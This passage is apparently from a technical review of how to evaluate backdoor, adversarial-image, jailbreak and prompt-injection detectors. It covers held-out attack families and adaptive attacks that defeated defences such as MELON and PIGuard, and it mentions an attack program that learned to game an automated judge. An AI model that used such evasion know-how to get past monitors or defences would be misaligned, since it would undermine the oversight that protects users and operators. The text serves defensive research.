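TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption to an image, such as added noise, at severities from 1 to 5. For each kind, it records the lowest severity that changes the model's prediction, or 6 if none does. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers. On clean images, most corruptions tend to change the prediction at similar severities. An image with a trigger tends to be very robust to some corruptions and fragile under others, so its score is higher.

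Liu and colleagues tested TeCo on seven backdoor attacks and set the threshold in three ways. The table gives the average accuracy for two kinds of network, on test sets with nearly equal numbers of clean and triggered images.

| Threshold | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of 50 clean images | 90.5% | 88.9% |
| One value for all attacks, averaged from the best threshold for each | 86.3% | 82.3% |
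| Set by hand at 1 | 79.2% | 78.7% |

The clean-data threshold did best, even though the second method uses examples of every attack in the test. This may be because the clean-data threshold adjusts to each backdoored model. Because it is an average and not a quantile, it isn't set to give a particular FPR. If clean scores were spread evenly around their average, it would flag half of all clean images. It works here because many clean images score exactly zero. With the threshold at zero, average accuracy for convolutional networks was 69.7%, which is possible only if roughly 40% or more of the clean images score zero.

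Liu and colleagues calculated the second threshold by finding the threshold with the highest F1 on each attack and averaging those thresholds. It is therefore a known-attack threshold, although they present it as a realistic option for a defender who must choose one value for all possible attacks. Their main results depend even more on attack data, because the average F1 of 0.939 uses the best possible threshold for each combination of attack, data set and network.

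TeCo's threshold is set by hand, which supports the paper's claim that the method needs no extra data. The paper tests thresholds of 0, 0.5 and 1, and features the results for 1 in its main text. On average, 1 was barely better than 0.5, but the best choice varied by data set. For convolutional networks, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 increased accuracy on traffic signs from 78.0% to 92.4% and reduced it on Tiny-ImageNet from 79.3% to 65.0%. A defender without labelled data could not know which value to use.

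### A threshold fixed at zero

Pal and colleagues wanted to identify poisoned training images without clean data or a threshold chosen by the user. All 12 earlier methods they compared needed at least one of these. Nine required the user to set a threshold, often by a rule of thumb or from the assumed share of poisoned data. Four required clean data, and one of those four also required a threshold.

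Their method builds on scaled prediction consistency, which multiplies an image's pixel values by each whole number from 2 to 12 and counts how often the model's prediction stays the same. The prediction should be more stable for a poisoned image, because the model strongly associates the trigger with the target class. However, multiplying the pixel values brightens the image, which can erase the trigger. A dark object in a clean image can also remain recognisable at every scale, which makes the image look poisoned.

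To deal with both problems, Pal and colleagues try to find the part of the image that contains the trigger. They subtract a small constant from the pixel values and apply a mask that hides most of the image. Each of the 11 scales counts as +1 if the prediction stays the same and −1 if it changes, and the image's score is the average. The method flags an image if its score is above zero, which means the prediction stayed the same at six or more scales.

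The method finds the mask by alternating between two steps. It first flags images using the current mask, which hides nothing at the start. It then adjusts the mask to hide as much of the picture as possible while keeping the predictions for the flagged images as stable as possible. Neither step needs labels that mark images as clean or poisoned.

These are some of the results with the threshold at zero.

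| Data set | Backdoor | Share poisoned | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets (a small patch) | 10% | 100% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend (a faint pattern over the image) | 10% | 99.9% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet (a slight warping of the image) | 10% | 87.9% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Blend | 0.3% | 90.4% | 12.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BadNets | 10% | 100% | 0.6% |
| ImageNet200 | Blend | 10% | 93.5% | 0.3% |

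The Adaptive-Blend result is impressive because that attack uses very few poisoned images and aims to keep their features close to those of clean images. But the FPR on CIFAR-10 stays above 10% however few images are poisoned. If 0.3% of a 50,000-image training set is poisoned, the method would catch about 136 of the 150 poisoned images and also flag about 6,000 clean ones, so only 2% of the flagged images would be poisoned.

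The threshold of zero follows from the design of the score, but the constant subtracted from the pixels still has to be chosen. Pal and colleagues say that 0.1 was enough for the method to succeed, and that most of the values they tried worked well. They could judge this only on data sets where they knew which images were poisoned.

The method also depends on the trigger surviving the change in brightness. On DFST, a backdoor that changes the style of the whole image, its AUROC was 0.575, close to guessing. Three of the four other methods tested scored between 0.77 and 0.89. Pal and colleagues acknowledge this possible limitation, but they leave DFST out of their table of TPRs and FPRs.

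They also retrained models without the flagged images. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.5%, but the model's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 88.4% to 81.4%. For Blend on ImageNet200, the method removed 93.5% of the poisoned images and the retrained model kept its accuracy, but the attack still succeeded 89.3% of the time.

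## Testing on attacks left out of the tuning

Researchers can test how a detector handles unfamiliar attacks by leaving one attack family out of the tuning and using it only for testing. This requires several families but no new attack examples. Researchers also have to keep the left-out family away from every entry point listed earlier, because it can influence the detector through any of them.

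### The procedure

1. Sort the attack examples into families by how each attack works, before looking at any results.
2. Set one family aside.
3. Use the remaining data to choose everything else: features, layers, weights, reference data, other settings and the threshold. Then freeze the detector.
4. Measure the TPR on the family set aside, and the FPR on harmless inputs that played no part in step 3.
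5. Start again from scratch with each of the other families set aside in turn.
6. Report the TPR for every family and point out the lowest.

How the attacks are grouped into families largely determines how hard the test is. For instance, holding out only BIM leaves FGSM, a closely related attack, in the tuning data. A sensible rule is to put two attacks in the same family if someone who had the first could produce the second by changing a setting.

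The lowest TPR matters because an average can hide a family that the detector misses completely. But with many small families, the lowest value will be low partly by chance. Suppose a detector would catch 80% of each of 12 families in the long run, and the test has 50 examples of each. The lowest of the 12 measured TPRs would be about 71% on average. A report should give the number of examples in each family, and a researcher who finds a very low TPR in a small family should collect more examples before drawing conclusions.

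To measure how much knowledge of the attack was worth, researchers also need a second run with the family included in the tuning:

value of knowing family f = TPR on f when tuned with f − TPR on f when tuned without f

Both runs need the same test examples and the same FPR. Comparing a detector's result on a known attack with its result on a different, held-out attack is not enough, because one attack may be easier to detect. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, give a small example with artificial data. They trained a classifier to separate two clouds of points, then attacked it in two ways. A cross-entropy attack pushes points across the boundary into the wrong class, while a Gini attack pushes them towards the boundary, where the classifier is least certain. The table gives the accuracy of a simple detector.

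| Detector trained on | Tested on cross-entropy attack | Tested on Gini attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy attack | 71% | 62% |
| Gini attack | 63% | 87% |
| Both | 66.3% | 79.8% |

A detector trained on the Gini attack reaches 87% accuracy on it, 25 points more than the detector in the first row, which was not. The nine-point drop along that row therefore understates the effect of not knowing the attack. Adding a second attack to the training data can also make a detector worse on the first, as the last row shows.

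Each round of the procedure leaves out a different attack family, so each produces a different detector. If a company then tunes its final product on all the families, nobody has tested that product on an unfamiliar attack. The held-out results measure how well the method of building detectors works, and they apply to the final product only if adding one more family to the tuning data doesn't change the detector much.

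Some researchers instead tune on one attack family and test on all the others, as Lee and colleagues did with FGSM. This is usually a harder test, and it suits a defender who has seen very few attacks. Leaving out one family at a time better suits a defender who has collected every published attack and is waiting for the next one.

### How a held-out family gets back in

Researchers usually make jailbreak prompts by applying an attack to a list of plainly worded harmful requests, such as AdvBench. If they apply ten attacks to the same list and hold out one attack, the detector has already seen every request in nine other disguises. It may recognise the request and not the attack. The remedy is to divide the requests as well:

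tuning data = all families except f, applied to the first group of requests

test data = family f, applied to the second group of requests

Testing the same detector on family f with the first group of requests shows how much the overlap would have helped. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) avoided the equivalent problem for images by splitting the original images into training and test sets before making altered copies.

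Templates cause a similar leak. In the data set of Piet and colleagues, 3,000 jailbreaks come from 76 templates, so a random split would put the same wording in both the tuning and test sets. Two collections can also contain the same template under different names. Researchers can guard against this by keeping all prompts from a template on the same side of the split and searching for near-duplicates across families.

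Reference data need the same search, as Tehabsim and colleagues showed by expanding MTK's bank with prompts that resembled one suffix attack. A detector built on a released safety classifier also depends on the examples used to train that classifier. If the classifier's developers haven't published a list of those examples, nobody outside the team can confirm that an attack was held out.

Detectors are easier to test on held-out attacks when their thresholds can be set without attack examples. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* sets its thresholds from safe inputs, so every jailbreak family is held out at that step. Auditors still have to check how the developers chose the other settings.

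An organiser can also enforce the separation. ASVspoof 2015 was a contest for detectors of artificial speech made to fool systems that identify people by voice. The organisers gave contestants examples of five spoofing methods for training and development, then tested the detectors on those five and five others. They scored the detectors separately on the known and unknown methods. Contestants couldn't tune on the unknown methods because they had no examples of them. A contest can use each hidden attack only once, since researchers can tune on the test data as soon as it is public.

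### Early tests with adversarial images

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) trained a small neural network to detect altered images from an image classifier's internal features. They used one attack to make an altered copy of every training image, and trained the detector to tell the copies from the originals. They then tested it on other attacks and on larger and smaller changes to the images.

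These are its accuracies on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with equal numbers of original and altered images, so guessing would give 50%. L∞ measures the size of a change as the largest change to any one pixel value, and L2 measures it as the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

| Trained on | FGSM | BIM (L∞) | BIM (L2) | DeepFool (L2) | DeepFool (L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
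| FGSM | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| BIM (L∞) | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
| BIM (L2) | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| DeepFool (L2) | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepFool (L∞) | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

Training a detector on DeepFool suggests that detection carries over well to new attacks, since accuracy never falls below 81%, but training on FGSM suggests the opposite. The two versions of BIM use the same algorithm and differ only in how they measure perturbation size, yet a detector trained on the L2 version is only 61% accurate on the L∞ version. On this evidence, they belong in separate families.

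The pattern also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, detectors generalised well between the L2 and L∞ versions of each attack, but those trained on DeepFool did poorly on the other attacks. The detector's position may explain part of the contrast with ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues attached the detector to a deeper layer for DeepFool than for the other attacks because that layer worked best, but on ImageNet they used the same layer for every attack.

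Detectors trained on small changes generally worked on larger ones, but not the reverse. The one exception was on ImageNet, where a detector trained on the smallest L2 version of BIM stayed at chance level, while a detector trained on changes three times as large was 78% accurate on those same small changes. Training a detector on the attack it is tested against therefore doesn't always give the best result.

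### The LID detector

Ma and colleagues based their detector on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an estimate of how many dimensions the data around a point seem to fill. On a flat sheet, doubling the distance from a point takes in about four times as many neighbours. In a solid block it takes in eight times as many. The estimate uses the distances r₁ to r_k from an input to its k nearest neighbours among normal images:

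LID = −1 / [average of log(r_i / r_k)]

With four neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is 1.7. With neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, it is 8.5, because neighbours in a space with many dimensions tend to be at nearly the same distance. Ma and colleagues expected altered images to have higher values, since an attack can change an image in directions that natural images don't vary in. They calculated the estimate at every layer of the classifier and combined the values with logistic regression.

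They trained the detector first on the attack it would be tested on, and then only on the fast gradient method (FGM, closely related to FGSM). They did the same with two older scores, kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty. The second measures how much the classifier's output varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off. Each cell gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10, first after training on the tested attack and then after training on FGM.

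| Score | BIM, stopped at first success | BIM, 50 steps | JSMA (changes few pixels) | Optimisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 82.5 / 82.3 | 99.8 / 91.6 | 95.9 / 89.9 | 98.9 / 93.3 |
| Kernel density | 68.4 / 69.2 | 98.7 / 89.7 | 85.8 / 85.7 | 91.4 / 91.2 |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 81.6 / 81.7 | 97.3 / 2.7 | 87.4 / 86.8 | 91.4 / 91.3 |

LID lost between 0.2 and 8.2 points, which supports the claim that these attacks leave a similar trace. Bayesian uncertainty lost almost nothing on three attacks but failed on the fourth, 50-step BIM. Its two AUROCs for that attack add up to 100, so the ranking was exactly reversed, much as with the older detector that Lee and colleagues tested. Ma and colleagues also attribute this to the classifier's high confidence after many steps. An average over the four attacks would have made this failure look like a moderate loss.

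The four attacks were not completely held out. Ma and colleagues chose the number of neighbours, k, by the highest AUROC averaged over all five attacks, and they don't mention choosing it again for this test. The effect is probably small for LID, since its AUROC varies little with k in their plots. They also rescaled the test attacks "to fit the training data". If that means they used the test images' own range of values, the detector would need a whole batch of attacks before it could score one.

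Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found a different weakness by varying the optimisation attack's confidence setting, which controls how firmly the attack pushes an image into the wrong class. Ma and colleagues had used only the lowest value, zero. Lu and colleagues tried five values and added a related attack, EAD, which also penalises the sum of the pixel changes. They trained a new LID detector for every combination of attack and confidence, but the detectors still caught fewer than half of the altered CIFAR-10 images in 11 of 15 settings.

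| Attack | Confidence | Caught, trained on the same setting | Caught, trained on all five confidence values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation (CW) | 0 | 89.2% | 44.6% |
| Optimisation (CW) | 20 | 43.2% | 42.7% |
| Optimisation (CW) | 40 | 40.4% | 41.7% |
| EAD | 0 | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| EAD | 10 | 60.4% | 43.1% |
| EAD | 40 | 41.3% | 43.1% |

Training on more examples of the attack roughly halved detection in the first row. Lu and colleagues don't give FPRs for these figures, so a lower threshold might have caught more attacks, with an unknown increase in false alarms. But the AUROC also fell, from 99.1 in the first row to 84.2 after training on all five values.

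A held-out test that uses each attack only at its default setting can therefore leave out the versions that are hardest to detect. LID looked strong on the optimisation attack because it was trained and tested only on the easy version. Researchers should vary the attack's strength within the held-out family and report the detector's weakest result within that family too.

Lu and colleagues also made altered images with a different network and tried them on the target classifier. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught only 1% of the low-confidence CW images, but the classifier labelled 96% of them correctly, so the low detection rate overstates the detector's failure. The detector did fail on handwritten digits. It caught 31% of the EAD images with a confidence of 40, and the classifier labelled under 2% correctly, so about two thirds of the images both escaped detection and fooled the classifier.

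### MEAD and the every-attack rule

Granese and colleagues built MEAD, a framework that tests a detector against many attacks at once. They argued that earlier papers had tested detectors on only one attack and implicitly assumed it was known, which made the results too optimistic and the comparisons unfair.

Granese and colleagues tested five detectors. Three learn from attack examples: LID, NSS (which uses statistical regularities of natural images) and KD-BU (which combines kernel density with Bayesian uncertainty). They trained these three on a single attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), at a single strength. PGD works like BIM but starts from a randomly disturbed copy of the image. The other two detectors learn from clean images only. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's predictions for an image and for simplified copies of it, and MagNet measures how well a network trained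 on clean images can reconstruct the input.

The test attacks included two that only query the classifier and one that rotates and shifts the image, as well as PGD, FGSM, BIM, CW and DeepFool. For PGD, FGSM and BIM, the researchers varied the objective, the quantity that the attack tries to increase. They used cross-entropy, the Gini score, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Fisher–Rao distance. The last two measure how far the classifier's output has moved from its original value.

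The researchers grouped the attacks by strength and by how the size of the change to the image was measured (L2, L∞ or L1, which is the sum of all pixel changes). They applied every attack in a group to each image and discarded the altered copies that didn't fool the classifier. For that group, the image counted as caught only if the detector flagged every remaining copy. They scored harmless images in the ordinary way.

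| Detector | Trained on attack examples | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | FPR at 95% TPR, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | Yes | 71.8 | 66.1% | 90.7 |
| LID | Yes | 64.0 | 81.8% | 85.4 |
| KD-BU | Yes | 53.0 | 95.2% | 51.5 |
| Feature squeezing | No | 66.4 | 73.6% | 72.8 |
| MagNet | No | 64.6 | 69.7% | 93.4 |

Granese and colleagues concluded that detectors trained on a specific attack don't generalise well enough, because they did about as well as the two trained without attacks. The table supports a weaker claim, that training on one PGD setting brought no clear advantage. But the five detectors differ in much more than their training data, and the ranking of MagNet and NSS reverses between the two sets of images.

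The fall in performance under the every-attack rule is weaker evidence about the effect of not knowing the attack. Granese and colleagues scored the same detectors both on one objective at a time and on all of them together, so only the scoring changed. The next table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10 for the L1 group, which contains PGD with the four objectives.

| Detector | Cross-entropy | Kullback–Leibler | Gini | Fisher–Rao | Every attack must be caught |
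|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 67.4 | 67.1 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 62.9 |
| KD-BU | 70.0 | 70.0 | 74.3 | 69.8 | 50.9 |
| Feature squeezing | 92.8 | 92.9 | 73.5 | 92.9 | 75.4 |

KD-BU scored about 70 or more on every objective separately but only 50.9 on all four together. It evidently missed different attacks on different images, and the misses added up under the rule. Feature squeezing also fell, from about 93 to 75.4, but narrow training can't explain the drop because the method isn't trained on attacks. Its combined result reflects its weakness against one objective, Gini. The combined AUROC is slightly higher than the one for Gini alone because the Gini attack often fails to fool the classifier, so the combined test includes images on which only attacks that are easier to detect succeeded.

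Simple arithmetic shows how severe the rule can be. If a detector catches each of four attacks on 90% of images, the share of images on which it catches all four lies between two limits:

1 − 4 × 0.10 = 60% ≤ share with all four caught ≤ 90%

Suppose a detector catches each of four attacks on 90% of images. It catches all four on 90% of images if it always fails on the same ones, 66% if its failures are independent, and 60% if it never fails twice on one image. With nine attacks and independent failures, the figure is 39%. The L∞ groups contain 12 or 13 attacks, of which about eight to ten typically fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier, so the rule that a detector must catch every successful attack is hardest on detectors there.

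The rule also lowers the AUROC that guessing would give, which is normally 50%. A harmless image has one score, while an attacked image in effect gets the lowest score among its m altered copies. If all the scores were random and independent, the harmless image would have the lowest of the m + 1 scores with probability 1/(m + 1), so guessing would give an AUROC of 20% with four attacks and 10% with nine. Granese and colleagues describe KD-BU as worse than random in most settings, and its AUROC was as low as 29.2% in one L∞ group. But about eight attacks per image succeeded in that group, so independent random scores would have given only about 11%. The scores for copies of the same image are probably related, so the true level for guessing is probably between 11% and 50%.

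The averages in the main table give equal weight to four groups: L1, L2, L∞, and rotated or shifted images. The last group has only one attack, so the every-attack rule doesn't affect it. NSS has an AUROC of 88.5 on that group, which raises its average to 71.8.

To isolate the effect of not knowing the test attacks, researchers would have to train the detectors on all of those attacks and score the detectors by the same rule. Granese and colleagues don't report such a run. Their rule is useful for measuring how a detector fares if an attacker can submit several versions of an image and needs only one to get through. For an attacker with a single attempt, the TPR for each family is the better guide.

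### Noticing a new jailbreak method

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses leave-one-out testing on a different task. Its system is designed to detect when a series of attack prompts starts coming from an unfamiliar method. A defender could then send the prompts for stricter review or collect examples for an update. The researchers used eleven attack methods and four language models, and called each method-model pair a source.

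The system measures how far the language model's internal representation of a prompt lies from each known source, using the Mahalanobis distance. It turns each distance into a p-value by comparing it with n stored prompts from that source:

p = (1 + number of stored prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1)

If four of 99 stored prompts are at least as far away, p is 0.05. A small p means that the prompt is unusual for that source. The main version, Persist-3, averages −log p over the last ten prompts for each known source, then takes the smallest average. It raises an alarm when this smallest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. It uses the smallest because a prompt from one known source will normally look unusual for the others, and an alarm should mean that none of the known sources explains the recent prompts.

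Qian and colleagues set the threshold using only known sources, allowing alarms on at most 1% of validation series from a single source and at most 5% of those that switched between two. They then ran series of 1,000 prompts that switched to the held-out method halfway through. Persist-3 detected the change in 45.8% of them. A second version, SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole series, detected it in 64.8%. Neither raised an alarm on any of 1,835 test series from a single known source.

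These percentages measure how often the system noticed the new method within 500 prompts, so they are not TPRs for single prompts. They vary a lot with the method held out. Qian and colleagues resampled the held-out methods and got a 95% interval of 33.5% to 62.7% for Persist-3. New methods that resembled a known source were the hardest to notice, with a correlation of 0.98 between detection and distance from the nearest known source. That correlation follows almost directly from how the system works, because they calculated the distance from the same p-values the system uses.

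The paper's "false positive rate" is the share of known-attack series that set off an alarm. The test series contain no harmless traffic. Ordinary prompts might well look unlike every known attack too, and then the system would need another detector to pick out the attacks first.

Qian and colleagues also replayed stored prompts through two existing detectors with the new system added. MTK alone stopped 39.7% of the jailbreaks that had originally worked, and 47.1% with Persist-3 or 49.7% with SR-DKW. For Prompt Guard 2, a released prompt classifier, the figures were 30.4%, 37.4% and 40.0%. An extra alarm cannot reduce the number stopped, so the number of additional prompts escalated matters as much as the gain. Of every 100 additional prompts escalated, five to eight were successful jailbreaks. The rest were attack prompts that had failed against the model.

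Qian and colleagues disclose that they designed their main data split after seeing earlier results on held-out methods, a leak that would be hard to find from outside. They call the evaluation exploratory for that reason. They repeated it on a second split with a new threshold chosen by the same rule. On short series, 41.4% of new methods were detected, compared with 46.7% on the first split. The second split reused the same pool of prompts, so it tests whether the result depended on how they divided the data, but not whether it holds for other jailbreaks.

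### Unfamiliar attacks that ignore the detector

All of these held-out attacks were new to the detector, but they were designed to fool an image classifier or a chatbot, so they would evade LID or Persist-3 only by chance. Granese and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the detection method, and Qian and colleagues exclude an attacker who watches their system and switches methods to avoid an alarm.

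The TPR on a held-out family estimates how often the detector will catch new methods that people invent or borrow without regard to it. Someone who can try inputs against the detector, or who knows how it calculates its score, can keep the versions that pass and change the ones that don't. Holding out more published families makes the estimate more reliable, but it doesn't add any attacks adapted to the detector in this way.

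## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

In an adaptive test, the tester acts as an attacker who knows the detector and keeps trying attacks until one works or the budget runs out. The defender has committed first, so the test concerns what the detector can guarantee once attackers have seen it, which is the left side of the order-of-moves inequality. The tester may still miss the best attack, so the measured ASR is a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve.

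### What the tester has to fix

The tester should decide in advance what the attacker knows and can observe, how many attempts the attacker gets, what counts as a success, and how to tell whether the attack is strong enough for its failure to be evidence that the detector is robust.

Knowledge of a detector is easy to confuse with access to it. Carlini and Wagner's three levels describe how much the attacker knows about the detector. Nasr and colleagues instead sort attackers by whether they can observe everything inside the model, its output and the probabilities behind it, or only its output. An attacker may have read the paper describing a detector and still only be able to send it prompts.

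Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker even when attacks often succeed without that knowledge. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, looks for prompt injections by running an AI agent twice, the second time with a different task, and comparing the agent's actions. With one language model, an automated search got past MELON in 76% of cases when given no information about the defence, and in 95% when given full details from its paper and code.

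The budget matters because an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − q)^k

A detector that stops 99% of attempts leaves the attacker a 63% chance of getting through within 100 attempts and a 99.97% chance within 800. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better. Nasr and colleagues allowed a lot of computing because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much computing it takes to defeat. They accept that a defence can be secure because an attack would take too much computing, but they don't consider it secure on that basis if a cluster of GPUs could break it in a day.

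The result of an evaluation can depend on how it defines a successful attack. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar tried one attack that evaded the detector with all 100 prompts but produced no harmful answers, so its attack success rate was zero. Automated judges can also be fooled. One of the attack programs that Nasr and colleagues trained learned to get high scores without achieving the attack's goal, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

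The tester also has to hold the false positive rate fixed, or measure how much the detector hinders ordinary users, because a detector that flags every input has an attack success rate of zero.

### Ten detectors for manipulated images

Carlini and Wagner took the ten detectors from seven papers and tested each against different attackers in a fixed order. The zero-knowledge attacker came first, using a strong attack that made no attempt to avoid detection, and the perfect-knowledge attacker came second. They tried the limited-knowledge attacker only if the first had failed and the second had succeeded. An attacker who can succeed without knowing about the detector doesn't need partial knowledge of it, and one who fails with full knowledge won't succeed with less.

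Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers had believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker. All ten failed against an attacker with full knowledge. Carlini and Wagner also measured how much more an attacker had to alter an image when a detector was present. Five detectors made no difference, three made a slight difference, and two helped only on simple images. For one detector trained on attack examples, the average change to an image of a handwritten digit rose about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the increase was below 5%.

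This order saves work, but it depends on a well-made perfect-knowledge attack. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious way to build one often made a detector look much stronger than it was. A tester who stopped there would wrongly conclude that less informed attackers must fail too.

### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no new defences came with an adaptive test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them, although the defences' developers had already run adaptive tests on most.

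The defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate what share of all defences would fail. Getting past a defence meant lowering its accuracy below the published figure, though not always to zero. For instance, one defence scored 57% under its authors' attack and 43.9% under the new one. The same kind of network without the defence scored 42.5%, so the defence added very little.

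Many of the original tests reused an adaptive attack that somebody had designed for an earlier defence. Others simply stopped too soon. The authors of one defence, which combines several networks, had tested it with a range of similar attacks. Tramèr and colleagues started from an accuracy of 48% under attack and lowered it in stages:

| Change to the test | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
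| One setting corrected | 26% |
| Attack run for longer | 10% |
| Attack repeated three times | 7% |
| Newer attack added | 0% |

The newer attack did not exist when the defence came out, but the tools for the first three changes did.

Some weak tests can be recognised from their own results. The developers of a detector for altered speech recordings tried several adaptive attacks, which often failed even with no limit on how much they could change a recording. An attacker without limits should always succeed, so the attack had to be at fault. Tramèr and colleagues fixed it and reached a 100% success rate with small changes.

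"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing. AutoAttack, a leading automated tool at the time, had covered four of the same defences, but it only partly defeated two that the paper's own attacks broke completely, and many detectors can't be tested with it directly. The paper also offers an informal rule that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. If every researcher reuses the same adaptive attack, it therefore becomes another known attack that developers can tune their detectors to.

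### Checking the attack

An attack can fail because the detector is strong or because the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a way to tell which. They modify the defended classifier so that every test image is guaranteed to have at least one altered copy that fools it, then run the same attack on the modified version. If the attack often misses these copies, its failure against the real defence is weak evidence that the defence is strong.

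A simple model shows how much a weak attack can hide:

measured ASR = share of inputs with a successful attack × chance that the tester's attack finds it

If a perfect attacker could beat a detector on half of all inputs, but the tester's attack finds only 10% of those weaknesses, we would expect a measured attack success rate (ASR) of 5%.

Detectors need two versions of the check. In the regular version, the attack has to find a planted image that fools the classifier without being flagged. An attack that ignores the detector might pass by luck, because a detector made for one task may flag very little on another. In the inverted version, the attack has to find an image that the detector flags. Zimmermann and colleagues count the lower of the two scores.

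They applied the check to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, three of them detectors, with a pass mark of 95%. Eleven evaluations failed, and other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. The remaining two had no known break, so they were a better test of whether the check can predict one.

Against the first defence, the original attack found the planted images only 4% of the time. A programming error had left part of the network changing during the evaluation. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the error and ran the attack for longer, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The second defence was a detector, which its developers had tested with an attack that ignored it. That attack scored 26% on the regular version of the test and 63% on the inverted version. An attack that took the detector into account cut the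 accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the check. In one, the developers had a sound attack but aimed it at the wrong label. In the other, the planted images were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so a tester should always run random guessing for comparison. Four of the later attacks that had broken a defence failed the check. A tester therefore needs the check most when claiming that a detector withstood an attack, since a successful attack is enough to show that the detector can be beaten.

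Zimmermann and colleagues designed the check for image classifiers and expect developers of other kinds of defence to build their own version.

### Twelve defences for language models

In their October 2025 study of twelve defences, Nasr and colleagues attacked each one with whichever of four methods was most likely to succeed: attacks guided by the model's gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search, or human attackers.

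They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does simulated office and travel tasks while reading data that may contain injected instructions. The next table shows results for seven of them with two language models. The static ASR comes from a fixed attack supplied with the benchmark, and the adaptive ASR comes from the automated search. The first two defences change how the agent's prompt presents untrusted text, and the other five are detectors.

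| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static / adaptive ASR | GPT-5 Mini, static / adaptive ASR | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% / 90% | 0% / 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% / 71% | 0% / 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% / 94% | 0% / 75% | 72% |
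| Model Armor | 28% / 90% | 0% / 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% | 58% |

With no defence (first row), the static attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, so a static ASR of 0% for this model is not evidence for or against any of the seven defences. With Gemini, PromptGuard lowered the adaptive ASR only from 100% to 94%. PIGuard did best, but the agent completed about half as many ordinary tasks with it.

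The search could make up to 800 attempts in each case but seldom needed that many. With Gemini, the median number of attempts before the first success was 13 without a defence and 46 with PIGuard, counting only cases where the search succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues did not test defences that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted data, because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such defences suit a narrower range of tasks, and the results for the twelve defences they tested don't apply to them.

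The people competed in an online contest with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent work, but nobody told them whether it had a defence. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, since many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three entrants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

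Dividing the successes by all the entries submitted gives a very different figure. With a defence in place, between 0.0% and 43.7% of submissions worked, depending on the defence and the model. In 17 of the 30 pairs of challenges that Nasr and colleagues report, submissions succeeded more often with the defence than without it. This is probably because people with different skills put different amounts of effort into the two challenges, not because the defences helped the attackers. The success rate per submission therefore reflects who took part as well as how good the defence is.

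### Static and adaptive results from different cases

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compared static and adaptive attacks, again on AgentDojo. It tested seven existing defences, using six adaptive attacks that could observe only what the agent did. With the model Qwen3-4B, the highest ASR against each defence, averaged over the defences, was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign (a model trained to ignore injected instructions) had a low ASR under static attacks, but up to 50% under adaptive ones.

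The two averages are not directly comparable. The static ASR comes from 420 cases. Adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40 cases, chosen for their vulnerability. Some of the gap must come from this selection, and the published averages don't show how much.

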